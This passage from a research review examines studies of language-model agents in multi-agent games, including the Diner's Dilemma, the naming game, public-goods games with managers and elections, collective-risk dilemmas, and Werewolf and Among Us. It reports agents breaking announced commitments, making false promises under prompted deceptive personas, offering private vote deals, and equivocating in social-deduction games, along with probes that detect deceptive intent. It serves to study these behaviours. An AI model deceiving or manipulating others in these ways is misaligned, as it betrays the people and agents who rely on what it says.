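Shi and colleagues describe four patterns in how often agents broke their announcements over time. In some games the rate stayed high. GPT's, for example, never fell below 90% in the Diner's Dilemma. In others it collapsed almost at once. Claude broke every announcement in the first round of the Diner's Dilemma, 6% in the second and between 12% and 28% after that. In a third group the rate declined slowly, as when Llama's fell from 72% to 10% in Weakest Link. They find a rise only for GPT in the Volunteer's Dilemma, from 10% to about a third. Llama arguably fits this fourth pattern too, since its rate in that game dropped from 98% to 41% in the second round and then rose to 70%.

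The agents did not always cooperate more as they became more honest. Claude's payoff in the Diner's Dilemma stayed at 2.00 throughout, so the agents kept ordering the expensive dish but stopped announcing the cheap one. In the Public Goods game, a group that contributes *c* tokens per agent earns an average of 5 − *c* + 1.5*c*, or 5 + *c*/2. Claude's rate of broken announcements fell from 100% to 8% while its payoff rose from 5.00 to 6.07, so its contributions grew from nothing to about two tokens. GPT's rate fell from 97% to 5%, but its payoff also fell, from 5.50 in the second round to 5.03 in the last, so its contributions dropped from one token to almost none.

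### Who loses in mixed groups

When one Llama agent joined four GPT agents in the Diner's Dilemma and announced first, it earned 0.82 per round and they earned 2.37. Among four Claude agents, it earned 0.02 and they earned 2.62. When it announced last, after hearing everyone else, it earned even less, 0.23 among GPT agents and −0.10 among Claude agents. A lone Claude agent among four Llama agents earned 5.99, about four points more than each of them. In groups of Claude and GPT agents, every agent ordered the expensive dish and earned 2.00. The gaps in payoff appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten.

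Shi and colleagues explain this by saying that Llama treats announcements as commitments, while GPT and Claude treat them as cheap talk. Their figures fit this explanation poorly. With four agents that always order the expensive dish, Llama earns 2 points if it does the same and −1.8 if it orders the cheap one. Its average payoffs therefore imply that it ordered the cheap dish in 31% of rounds with GPT and 52% with Claude, and these shares also reproduce the majorities' payoffs of 2.37 and 2.62. But the GPT agents broke 79% of their announcements, so they mostly announced the cheap dish, while the Claude agents broke only 14% and mostly announced the expensive one. Llama was therefore more generous to the Claude agents, even though they mostly announced selfish orders. Among its own copies, which nearly all announced the expensive dish, it almost always ordered the cheap one. A tendency to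 order the cheap dish largely regardless of announcements would explain more of these results.

Whether Llama agents earn less than GPT agents also depends on the make-up of the group. In a group of two Llama and three GPT agents, the Llama agents earned 4.38 each, 2.85 more than the GPT agents.

A payoff gap can arise without exploitation. Shi and colleagues write that gaps in El Farol stayed below 0.40, but their full results include a lone Claude agent that earned 8.55 while four Llama agents earned 0.04. The Llama agents had announced that they would go to the bar and then stayed at home, which left the bar free for Claude. Playing with Claude did not lower their earnings, since they also earned about zero when they played among themselves.

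### Strategic content or any text at all

That study includes announcements in every condition, so it cannot show how agents would play without them. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) compares play with and without messages in four small open models. Pairs played the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt, Snowdrift (in which the best reply is always the opposite of the other player's move) and Harmony (in which cooperation is always best). In half of the 19,200 pairs, both agents sent one short sentence before each of ten rounds. The prompt told them not to disclose their actions or strategy, so they made no explicit commitments that they could break.

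The experiment measured how often an agent changed its action from one round to the next. Messages lowered this switching rate from 63.8% to 18.9% on average. Across 96 combinations of model, game and cover story, messages significantly reduced switching in 71 and increased it in five. Those five all used stories about friends or colleagues. Agents also earned higher payoffs with messages. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation rose from 42% to 72% of rounds.

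Much of the average drop in switching comes from two models that behaved strangely in the silent games. An agent that flips a coin each round switches half of the time, but Qwen 2.5 switched 94% of the time and Granite 3.3 92%. Most of their agents alternated between A and B every round, even in Harmony, where this loses points. The drop was much smaller for the other two models, from 32% to 17% for Gemma 2 and from 37% to 29% for Falcon 3. Lorè and colleagues never swapped the labels or their order, and they acknowledge that a tendency to avoid repeating the last answer would produce the same pattern. If the agents had this tendency, the messages may mainly have interrupted it.

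To find out which part of a message matters, they took 38,400 decisions from games with messages and put each one to the model again, changing only the latest message. They recorded the probability *p* of choosing A and calculated the chance that two neighbouring rounds would produce different actions:

E = *p*ₜ(1 − *p*ₜ₊₁) + (1 − *p*ₜ)*p*ₜ₊₁

If *p* is 0.9 in both rounds, E is 0.18. If *p* is 0.5 in both, E is 0.5, because the agent is undecided. If *p* falls from 0.9 to 0.1, E is 0.82, because the agent has changed its mind. A message can therefore make play steadier by increasing the agent's certainty or by keeping its preference from changing.

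The next table gives the reduction in switching in percentage points, so a negative number means more switching. The first column of figures compares whole games with and without messages. The other three come from the replayed decisions and compare each text with no latest message.

| Model | Whole games | Partner's real message | Irrelevant text | Irrelevant text shown as the partner's message |
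|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 83.2 | 12.9 | 7.4 | −8.2 |
| Granite 3.3 | 73.5 | −0.8 | 2.4 | −10.9 |
| Gemma 2 | 14.5 | −0.4 | −0.6 | −6.4 |
| Falcon 3 | 8.3 | 4.4 | 4.8 | −0.5 |

The irrelevant text consisted of four facts, including that grass is green. It had more than half the effect of a real message in Qwen and worked as well as one in Falcon. In Granite and Gemma, the latest real message worked no better than no message. Content does matter when the source stays the same, since real messages from the partner worked better than irrelevant ones in all four models, by 5 to 21 points. But part of that advantage arises because irrelevant messages from a partner are disruptive.

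The replay can't show what caused the effect in whole games, because it changed only one message and kept the earlier ones and the steadier history that had developed alongside them. This may be why Granite shows a drop of 73.5 points in whole games but none in the replay. Playing whole games with an irrelevant sentence in every round would be a more direct test, but Lorè and colleagues did not run it.

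They did show that a message's effect on the models depended on the partner's last move. Compared with a message about mutual benefit, a message about prioritising one's own score raised expected switching in Gemma by 12 points if the partner had just chosen A, the cooperative option in the prisoner's dilemma, and lowered it by 24 points if the partner had chosen B. The effect reversed in the same way in Granite. In a further test on the prisoner's dilemma, they removed from the models' internal activations the component that separates these two messages, and switching in Qwen rose from 6% to 70%. They did not remove a random component for comparison, so some of the rise may come from general damage to the model.

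### Forgiveness and false promises

In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) examined the effect of messages when a defection might be an accident. They used one model, Gemma 3 12B, and a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The harness reversed 10% of moves at random. The prompt gave a 70% chance of another round, but every game lasted 30 rounds. Each agent had a neutral, benevolent or deceptive persona. The prompt for the deceptive persona invited the agent to consider misleading its opponent, so its lies are not emergent in the sense of being unprompted.

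Every pairing of personas played 15 games in silence and 15 with messages. After mutual defection, neutral agents returned to cooperation 9% of the time in silence and 22% with messages. In one silent game, an agent defected in round six to test its opponent. The two then retaliated out of step, and by round 20 they had settled into permanent defection. In a game with messages, both agents defected in rounds 16 and 17. One wrote that it hoped they could cooperate from then on, and they returned to cooperation in the next round.

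To identify strategies, Tirapongprasert and colleagues fed each game's history to a software library of known strategies and counted how often each would have made the agent's intended move. Without messages, neutral agents most resembled harsh versions of tit-for-tat, such as Two Tits for Tat, which answers a defection with two of its own. With messages, they most resembled more forgiving versions. Deceptive agents resembled always-defect in both conditions. These labels are again only a rough guide, but the higher rate of return to cooperation also supports the conclusion that messages made neutral agents more forgiving.

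The study also measures the messages, though not their variety. Tirapongprasert and colleagues sorted them by word patterns into categories such as promises to cooperate. Deceptive agents broke 84% of their cooperative signals, neutral agents 1.1% and benevolent agents none. The study also measured the mutual information between a message and the sender's next move, given the last observed moves. One bit would be enough to identify which of two equally likely moves the sender will make. Benevolent agents' messages carried 0.50 bits, neutral agents' 0.49 and deceptive agents' 0.02. The deceptive agents' figure was low because they promised cooperation in 89% of the rounds in which they defected and in 75% of those in which they cooperated.

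However, low mutual information does not mean that an agent is lying. An agent that promised to cooperate in every round and always did so would score zero, because neither its messages nor its moves would vary. An agent that always announced the opposite of its next move could score high if its moves varied, so truthfulness and informativeness need separate measures. What counts as a promise is also unclear here. The agent writes its message after choosing its move, and the harness delivers it before the next round, so the same sentence can be a false report about this round or a promise about the next.

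A classifier trained on the words of the deceptive agents' private reasoning did no better than chance at telling intended betrayals from accidental ones. In the experiment by Shi and colleagues, the agents' plans did reveal that they were about to break their word, but the prompt there asked for the intended action and the announcement side by side. Tirapongprasert and colleagues also trained a classifier on Gemma's internal activations, which separated intended from accidental betrayals perfectly, and they conclude that the model represents deceptive intent internally. But they read the activations at the point where the model declares its move, so the classifier may have detected the move rather than a plan to deceive. The comparison also contained only 25 rounds in which the agent had meant to cooperate.

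Finally, they calculated which personas would spread if those with above-average payoffs grew more common. With messages, a wholly benevolent population was stable in 70% of resampled versions of the data. But in the published payoffs, a benevolent agent earns 2.34 points per round against a neutral one, while a neutral agent earns 2.33 against another neutral agent, so benevolent agents spread because of an advantage of only 0.01 points. In a wholly benevolent population, each agent earns only 1.90. Two agents that always meant to cooperate would average 2.89 despite the random errors, but benevolent agents with messages intended to cooperate only 33% of the time. Their prompt told them to defend their score against exploitation, and they may have mistaken random errors for exploitation.

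With two players, a deceptive agent earned 1.69 points per round against a neutral one, well below the 2.33 that two neutral agents earned with each other, because its partner could defect in return. In a four-player game with a shared resource and public messages, where the others could not retaliate against one player alone, the deceptive agent gained from being able to talk.

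## Groups of agents over many rounds

In a larger group, an agent may rarely meet the same partner twice, so agreement can't depend on two agents getting used to each other.

### The naming game

In the naming game, a group has to agree on a name, but its members meet only two at a time and nobody sees the whole group. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran it with groups of 24 copies of one model. (*Science Advances* published the final version in 2025.) They used Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each interaction had four steps:

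1. The harness picked two agents at random.
2. Each agent received the rules, a list of ten letters in random order and a record of its last five interactions, with both players' choices and the points.
3. Both agents picked a letter. If the letters matched, each agent gained 100 points. If not, each lost 50.
4. The harness added the result to both records and picked the next pair.

The prompt described a game with one other player and did not mention a group. All letters carried the same reward, and there was no extra reward for agreement across the group. Groups of all four models still settled on a single letter, and so did a group of 200 Llama 3 agents. The shared letter is a convention, a choice that a group settles on even though another would have worked as well.

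When the only letters available were Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents kept their letter after 99.4% of matches and switched after 97.3% of mismatches. These two habits alone would not produce agreement, because when two mismatched agents both switch, they swap letters and the number of agents using each letter stays the same. Any shift towards one letter has to come from exceptions to these habits and from the agents' records of earlier rounds.

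All letters are equally good, so each should win about equally often. The table shows the results for Q and M. The last two columns give the number of "committed" agents (agents that always say the other letter) needed to overturn an established convention.

| Model | Single agents choosing M first | Groups settling on M | Needed to overturn M | Needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48.7% | 40 of 40 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
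| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.8% | 40 of 40 | 10 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| Llama 2 70B | 50.1% | 36 of 40 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

None of the first choices differs significantly from an even split, yet groups of each of the three Llama models strongly favoured M, an effect that Flint Ashery and colleagues call collective bias. A tiny preference that grows through interaction can't explain the Llama 3 result, because that model's single agents leaned slightly towards Q. The evidence for Claude is weak, since a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 about 8% of the time.

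The bias in Llama 3.1 appears at an agent's third interaction. An agent that had said Q to a partner who said M, and then M to a partner who said Q, next chose Q 45% of the time. With Q and M exchanged in this history, an unbiased agent would have chosen M 45% of the time, but the agent chose M 85% of the time. A single agent is therefore biased after certain histories, which agents create for each other in the game. Testing an agent with an empty memory would not reveal this bias.

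The naming game is the cleanest case of a group-level effect. The payoffs favour neither letter, the agents aren't prompted to form a group convention, the order of the list is random, and testing a single agent does not predict which letter wins.

The share of committed members needed to change a group's convention indicates how firmly the group holds it. In a human experiment, that share was about 25%. In the language model groups it ranged from 2% to 67%, and Llama 3.1 groups that started with Q moved to M without any committed agents. The Llama 3 figures are not strictly comparable because they come from only three runs per condition, with groups of 48 agents that each had a memory of three interactions.

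### Do the agents already know the answer?

In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) object that the models may be reproducing research from their training data. They showed the game's description to 14 models. Most identified it as a coordination game and gave repeating a successful choice as the right strategy, and many also predicted that play would converge. Barrie and Törnberg also note that the simulation code contains a rule that limits an agent's options to the last word that matched, which makes agreement more likely from the start.

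Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) report in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* that every model they asked took the prompt for a two-player game. If agents stuck with their first successful letter, different pairs would stick with different letters and the group would stay divided. Recognising the game may well explain why agents try to match their partners. It is a poor explanation of the collective bias, because a model can't infer from knowing about coordination games that M should become the group's choice over Q.

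The rule in the code does not seem essential either. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* by Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), agents keep a record of only their last five interactions, yet nearly all groups agree. For each of the 1,365 possible records, the researchers measured how likely each model was to pick each of two words, and then used these probabilities to simulate large groups. The group's behaviour thus follows from the individual responses and the random meetings, but researchers have to run the interactions to find out what it is.

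A more serious difficulty is that agents who all favour the same name from the start can agree without adjusting to each other. Bin Tareaf found signs of this in a naming game with his twelve small models. Ten of the models formed conventions when all agents saw the ten names in the same order. When he gave each agent its own order, seven of the eight models he tested still agreed in every run, but took 1.5 to 2.6 times as long. The eighth, Qwen2.5-7B, agreed in only two of three runs and took at least 14 times as long. Flint Ashery and colleagues had shuffled their lists of names from the beginning.

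Bin Tareaf's results also depend on details that should not matter. Phi-3 formed a convention in 90% of runs when the prompt described the agent's persona in a sentence, and in none when it gave the same information in a table.

### Group size and unequal partners

Flint and colleagues' simulations covered eleven word pairs and four models. Interaction could strengthen or reverse single agents' preference, or create one where they had none. For "her" and "his", single agents of all four models behaved almost alike, but groups of QwQ-32B and Phi-4 favoured "her" while groups of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 favoured "his". For "straight" and "gay", single Llama agents preferred "straight", while groups of six or more favoured "gay".

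Larger groups were more predictable. A few chance matches early on can decide which word a small group settles on, but in a large group they average out and the group drifts towards the word that the agents' responses favour. The size at which one word always won ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words, so results from 24 agents may be a poor guide to how a thousand would behave.

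Each of these groups contained copies of a single model. Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is the Influencer?*, mixed large, medium and small models from the same family. They filled each agent's memory with the label assigned to its model, a meaningless five-letter string, and had agents take turns as speaker and listener. The prompt offered no points and did not ask agents to agree, so this is a naming game without payoffs.

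In all seven families, the most capable model's label won most often. When 12 agents of a larger model faced 12 of a smaller one, the larger model's label won in 67% of trials for GPT-5 and Gemma 4, 81% for Claude and 83% for Qwen 3.5. When three models of similar size from different families competed, their labels won 39%, 36% and 25% of trials, much closer to an even split.

Minegishi and colleagues think that larger models exaggerate the majority in their memory. If an agent's own label makes up 60% of the labels in its memory, the agent uses that label more than 60% of the time, so its partners see it more often. They estimated the strength of this tendency in each model, and it ranked the models in the same order as their wins. But the estimates came from the same runs as the wins, so although they describe the results well, they are only weak evidence that the tendency caused them.

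### A shared pool with a manager

When agents share a resource, agreement is not enough, because each gains by taking more or giving less. In GovSim, a 2024 simulation by Piatti and colleagues, agents had to share a resource without exhausting it. They tended to overuse it, and communication was critical to sustaining it. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) point out that all agents in such studies have the same role. Their Hierarchical Game gives one agent power over the others.

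Five agents play 20 rounds. In each round, every agent receives 20 tokens and puts *c* of them into a pool. The pool grows by 60% and the harness divides it equally, so agent *i* earns

πᵢ = (20 − cᵢ) + 1.6 × (c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + c₄ + c₅)/5

A token in the pool returns only 0.32 to the agent that gave it. Each agent earns 32 if all five give everything and 20 if nobody gives anything. But if four give everything and one free-rides, the free-rider earns 45.6 and the others earn 25.6 each.

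In some versions, one agent is the manager. It sees what each agent gave, while the other agents, called workers, see only the total. The manager can spend up to 10 tokens on punishment and up to 10 on rewards. For each token, the manager loses one point and the agent it chooses loses three if punished or gains three if rewarded. In versions with elections, the agents vote for a manager every five rounds. The manager defends its record, the candidates give speeches and may send private offers to voters, and the candidate with the most votes wins. Agents may also have a public channel that everyone reads and a private channel to one other agent.

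The next table gives the percentage of decisions that counted as cooperative, with the average contribution in brackets, for groups that had no manager and whose agents all used the same model. Seyedin and colleagues ran the silent condition in two experiments.

| Model | Silent, first | Silent, second | Private only | Public messages | Both channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 (10.0) | 100 (10.0) | 100 (16.6) | 100 (20.0) | 100 (19.9) |
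| GPT-4o | 99.7 (10.0) | 99.5 (10.0) | 100 (10.0) | 100 (12.4) | 100 (10.0) |
| DeepSeek V3 | 64 (8.4) | 97 (9.7) | 98 (13.5) | 100 (15.1) | 100 (15.1) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96 (12.0) | 55.5 (5.6) | 31.5 (3.3) | 99.5 (15.0) | 93 (18.5) |
| Grok 3 | 16 (1.5) | 4.5 (0.4) | 77.5 (12.2) | 95 (19.0) | 95 (19.0) |
| Qwen Plus | 0 (0.0) | 0 (0.0) | 15.5 (1.2) | 55.5 (5.3) | 62 (5.7) |
| Average | 63 (7.0) | 59 (5.9) | 70 (9.5) | 92 (14.5) | 92 (14.7) |

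Cooperation rose from 59% without messages to 92% with public messages, but only to 70% with private messages alone. These percentages count any contribution above zero as cooperation, so an agent that gives one token counts as much as one that gives 20. Claude scored 100% in every condition, even though public messages doubled its contribution. The average contribution is more informative. It rose from 5.9 tokens without messages to 14.5 with public messages and 9.5 with private ones.

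The two silent columns should agree, because both describe groups of one model with no manager and no messages. But Gemini's cooperation rate is 96% in one and 55.5% in the other, and DeepSeek's is 64% and 97%, respectively. Seyedin and colleagues do not explain the difference. They report no variance, and they give the number of trials as five in the main text but two to five in the appendix. The average effect of public messages holds with either baseline. For Gemini, however, public messages nearly doubled the cooperation rate relative to the 55.5% baseline but made almost no difference relative to the 96% baseline.

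They also conclude that a manager "rescues" models that free-ride, but most of the apparent effect comes from messages. The conclusion is based on Grok's rise from 16% cooperation to 100%. The 16% comes from silent groups, while the groups with a manager could also send messages. With both channels and no manager, Grok already reached 95%. Qwen reached 62% with messages alone and between 56% and 76% with messages and a manager.

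In Bin Tareaf's four-player version of the game, letting any agent pay to punish another lowered final contributions in four of the nine models he could compare, whereas punishment raises contributions in human experiments.

Mixed groups cooperated more than groups made up only of Qwen or only of Grok. With an elected manager, every mixture of five models reached 99% to 100% cooperation. Without a manager, cooperation stayed at 99.5% in the mixture that left out Qwen but fell to between 80.5% and 90% in the others. Seyedin and colleagues infer that a group can keep one free-rider cooperating but not two. Four Claude agents kept one Qwen agent cooperating, which fits this inference. But cooperation fell to 85.5% in the mixture without Grok, even though Qwen was the only model in it that free-rode heavily when grouped with copies of itself. The models a free-rider is grouped with may therefore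 matter more than the number of free-riders.

### Salaries, secrecy and elections

Seyedin and colleagues then paid the manager five extra tokens per round and counted private "deal offers", defined as promises of a reward in exchange for a vote. With the salary, Claude's rate rose from 20.0 to 23.8 offers per 100 decisions and Qwen's from 12.0 to 26.0. Gemini (7.2), DeepSeek (4.2) and Grok (1.4) made offers only when the manager received the salary, and GPT-4o made none in either case.

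The counts depend on an automatic classification that nobody has checked against human judgement, and the published examples raise doubts about it. One of Qwen's "deal offers" only proposes that both agents contribute ten tokens, and doesn't mention a vote or an office. Some of the increase may therefore be ordinary coordination. The two sides kept only 18% of the deals that the researchers could follow to the end.

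Making punishment anonymous had a small effect on honesty. The share of broken promises rose from zero to 2.0% for Claude, 2.4% for GPT-4o and 4.3% for Grok. It stayed at zero for DeepSeek and hardly changed for Qwen, which broke more than a fifth of its promises either way. The punishment was barely anonymous, because only the manager could punish anyone. Changes this small are also hard to trust when the study's two silent baselines differ by up to 40 points.

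Elections rarely changed the manager. Groups whose agents all used the same model kept their manager in all 27 elections, and mixed groups replaced theirs in four of 48. Votes were spread over several candidates, so the sitting manager could win without a majority. Seyedin and colleagues conclude that only mixed groups change leaders, but there were too few elections to show this. If same-model groups also had an 8.3% chance of replacing the manager at each election, they would still keep the same manager through all 27 about 10% of the time.

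### Paying to prevent a disaster

To test whether high contributions came from teamwork or habit, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, varied how much players stood to lose. In their collective-risk dilemma, six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player pays 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the pool reaches 120 units, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise, a catastrophe destroys all savings with probability *p*.

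If all six players contribute equally, each pays 20 units and keeps 20. If nobody pays, each can expect to keep 40 × (1 − *p*) units, where *p* is the risk. At zero risk, each keeps all 40, so a payment helps nobody. At 10%, each can expect 36, so paying is a waste for players who care only about average earnings. At 90%, each can expect 4, so the group should pay. Paying and not paying give the same average earnings at *p* = 0.5.

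The table summarises games between copies of the same model. The target and payoff columns are averages over eleven risk levels from 0 to 1, for which the best possible payoff is 25.5. For the last column, players were told in the prompt that only their own final cash mattered.

| Model | Paid at zero risk | Games reaching the target | Expected payoff | Paid at zero risk with goal stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
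| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 98% | 18.9 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 100% | 20.0 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 70% | 19.2 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 2% | 10.9 | 4.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 100% | 5.0 | 36.7 |

Four models paid about the same at every level of risk above zero, and all but GPT-5.6 Luna also paid when there was no risk. In a human experiment with the same rules, groups reached the target in half of the games at 90% risk and in none at 10%. Gemini and Grok both reached the target every time, but Grok's players kept paying after the pool was full and earned a quarter of Gemini's payoff.

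In the original prompt, the group "must" reach the target, and the players' goal is not stated. A model that pays at zero risk may be following that wording. Neutral wording made little difference, but stating the goal nearly stopped Claude and Gemini from paying at zero risk. Both still paid about 20 units at 10% risk. A very cautious player might do the same, accepting a lower average payoff to avoid losing everything. Only GPT-5.6 Luna went from paying little at 10% risk (7.7 units) to paying the full share at 90% (20.1).

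Huynh and colleagues also asked the models, in separate calls, whether paying or keeping the money would earn more on average. Claude, Gemini and GPT mostly answered correctly, and their answers changed with the risk, but their payments hardly did.

The models responded to other players, but often not in a way that increased their earnings. In 1,000 games, one model played with five scripted partners that always paid 0, always paid 2, always paid 4 or copied the group. The model played perfectly in only 186 games, and in all of these the best play was the equal share that it tended to pay anyway. With partners that always paid 4, Grok wasted 16.2 units per game after the outcome was certain, and Qwen wasted 8.1. Poor arithmetic may explain part of this, since the prompt listed all payments but not their total.

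A strategy that works in a group of copies of one model can fail when one member is replaced by a different model. Groups of only Gemini agents always reached the 120-unit target, with each agent contributing exactly 2 units per round. Qwen agents usually contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the tenth. Five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent that plays this way collect 5 × 20 + 18 = 118 units, two short of the target, and groups with this mix succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. Claude's groups contributed slightly more than needed, so they could make up for the missing 2 units.

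### Which agents would spread?

Within any group, the player who contributes less keeps more, whether or not the group succeeds. This matters if people keep using the agents that earn the most. Vallinder and Hughes studied this kind of selection in 2024 using the donor game, in which an agent can give up something so that another receives more. Successful agents passed their strategies on to the next generation, and the level of cooperation that developed depended on the model. In a 2026 study by Celiktemel and colleagues, including Vallinder and Hughes, prompts evolved to favour defection when selection acted on individual agents but stayed cooperative when it acted on groups.

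Huynh and colleagues calculated which of their five models would spread if agents copied those with higher payoffs. In a population of six that all played in one group, Qwen did best because it contributed the least. After this copying, groups facing a 90% risk reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for groups of randomly picked models. In a population of 30 that formed new groups at random, Gemini did best when the risk was moderate or high. An agent that makes its group miss the target can still earn more than its five partners, but it earns less than agents in groups that succeed.

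### Measuring coordination itself

In Riedl's guessing game, ten agents' guesses have to add up to a hidden number. One agent alone has nobody to coordinate with, so unlike the naming game, this game has no single-agent test to compare with the group. Riedl therefore looked for synergy, which is information that several agents' guesses carry together but none carries alone.

For example, suppose two agents each guess high or low at random. The group hits the target if one guesses high and the other low, and the next round always has the same result as this one.

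| A | B | Result in the next round |
|---|---|---|
| high | high | miss |
| high | low | hit |
| low | high | hit |
| low | low | miss |

If you know only that A guessed high, a hit and a miss are equally likely, so A's guess gives no information about the next result. The same is true of B's. If you know both guesses, you know the result, which is one bit of information, all of it synergy. Riedl's score S is the information in the group's current result minus the sum of the information in each guess, which here is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1.

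If both agents always make the same guess, and both switch between high and low after every round, then either guess alone is enough to predict the next error, and so is the current error. The score is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, because it subtracts the shared information twice.

Because such overlap can hide synergy, Riedl used a second test on pairs of agents. It divides the information two agents' guesses give about their next guesses into four parts: what only agent A's guess gives, what only agent B's gives, what either guess gives on its own, and what only the two together give, which is the synergy.

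Riedl found synergy in all three conditions (plain instructions, personas, and personas with an instruction to think about the other agents) by pooling 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents in each. On the first test, about 3.5% of individual groups were significant at the 5% level, no more than chance would produce, so the test can't reliably show whether a particular group is coordinating.

A third test measured how well three agents' guesses together predict the group's next error. The guesses predicted it better than chance only in the condition with the extra instruction, and even there, adding a third agent's guess barely improved on the prediction from the best pair. Riedl suggests that the agents coordinate by reacting to the shared feedback on their total, which would not require more complicated links between them.

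*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) proposes this kind of analysis as a general standard and uses Riedl's experiment as its example for groups of agents. In that experiment, the three conditions had similar success rates, and neither synergy nor overlap predicted success by itself. Groups did better when they had both, which fits a task where the agents must aim for the same total while making different guesses.

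## Long games in free text: hidden roles, Diplomacy and price setting

In Werewolf, Diplomacy or a simulated market, agents write for many turns and accuse, bargain, explain and plan in their own words. These games produce the richest language in the field, but it is hard to tell from a transcript what caused an outcome. One remark can change a vote, the vote removes a player, and the rest of the game depends on who is left. Long games also cost more to run, so researchers repeat them less often, and a repetition can go differently even with the same setup. When Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*, restarted Werewolf games from saved points without changing anything, 14% to 16% of the votes changed.

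### Werewolf and Among Us

In Werewolf, also known as Mafia, a few players are secretly wolves and know who the other wolves are. They kill a player each night, and each day all the survivors talk and then vote to eliminate a suspect. The villagers win by eliminating every wolf, and the wolves usually win once there are as many wolves as villagers. Among Us adds a map, on which crewmates walk between rooms to complete tasks while impostors kill them out of sight. *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that Among Us players can compare each other's statements with what they saw, whereas Mafia players have no way to disprove them.

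In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) had copies of Llama 3.2 play 1,100 text-only games of Among Us, 100 for each of 11 combinations of crewmates and impostors. When an agent reported a body or called a meeting, the survivors discussed it for three rounds and then voted on whom to eject. Impostors won more often than crews. The length of the agents' speeches had almost no effect on who won. Crews that ejected more players did better, partly because the rules let a crew win by ejecting every impostor.

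### What a win rate or rating measures

The simplest score is the share of games an agent wins, but this depends on the roles it gets, and a single average would hide most of the differences between roles. *MINDGAMES* (2026), the report on a competition at the NeurIPS 2025 conference, found that agents in its Mafia games won more often as mafia than in any other role. One team raised its agent's win rate as a villager from 16% to 60%, while its rate as mafia was between 88% and 96%.

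Opponents matter too, so many tournaments use Elo ratings, which come from chess. An agent rated *d* points above its opponent should win with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

so a lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the time. Foaster's *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals* gives each of seven models one Elo rating as a wolf and another as a villager, as well as an overall rating. Each pair of models played ten matches, so each model played 60. If a model wins half of 60 matches, the 95% margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way, or roughly 90 Elo points. The separate ratings for each role rest on even fewer games.

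A rating also doesn't show why an agent won. The competition in *MINDGAMES* attracted 944 agents from 76 teams and used TrueSkill, which estimates each agent's skill and how uncertain that estimate is. The top agent in the division for small models made an invalid move in only 4 of its 130 Mafia games, but an opponent made one in 129 of them, and 61 games ended because an opponent forfeited. Games that ended early lasted fewer than three turns on average, instead of the normal 8 to 12, which left little time for deception. The organisers conclude that the Mafia ranking mostly reflects who survived other agents' errors. They suggest reading a ranking this way whenever more than about 30% of games contain errors and the typical failure comes less than halfway through a game.

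Public leaderboards also go out of date quickly. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* shows a Werewolf ranking from 22 January 2026, and The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games* reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top places in all the platform's games. Several generations of stronger models have appeared since. Google runs the platform and makes both Gemini models.

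### Coding lies and speech acts

To find out how agents deceive, researchers have to classify what they say. Milkowski and Weninger had Gemini label every statement in two ways. One was by type of speech act, such as a directive ("Let's all check Electrical next") or a representative, which asserts that something is true. The other was by type of deception:

- falsification, or stating something false;
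- concealment, or leaving out a relevant fact;
- equivocation, or being vague enough to mislead without saying anything false.

Gemini labelled 98% of statements as directives. Representatives made up 1.7% of impostors' statements and 0.5% of crewmates', which Milkowski and Weninger interpret as impostors denying and explaining more. But the labels are too unstable to support such a small difference. When the classifier was run three times on 34,882 statements, all three labels agreed for only 40.9% of them. They would have agreed for at least 94% if every run had labelled 98% of the statements as directives. The check against human coders also casts doubt on the labels, because two people agreed on only 72% of a sample of 50 statements. They would have agreed on at least 96% if each had called 98% of the sample directives.

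The deception labels were more stable, with all three runs agreeing in 87% of cases. Gemini agreed with human coders 86% of the time, and the human coders agreed with each other 73% of the time. Equivocation accounted for 91.2% of the labels, falsification for 2.2% and concealment for 0.7%, while the rest were missing or unusable. Milkowski and Weninger conclude that agents prefer ambiguity to outright lies, perhaps because safety training discourages false statements. However, their published scheme has no category for an honest statement, and crewmates' statements received deception labels too, so an honest crewmate who says "I was near Storage but didn't see much" could count as equivocating. A more direct test would compare alibis with the harness's record of where every agent was. This would show whether an alibi is false, but not whether a vague answer is meant to mislead.

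They also found more equivocation in games with more ejections and suggest that agents become evasive under pressure. But every ejection requires a meeting, so games with many ejections usually contain more statements of every kind.

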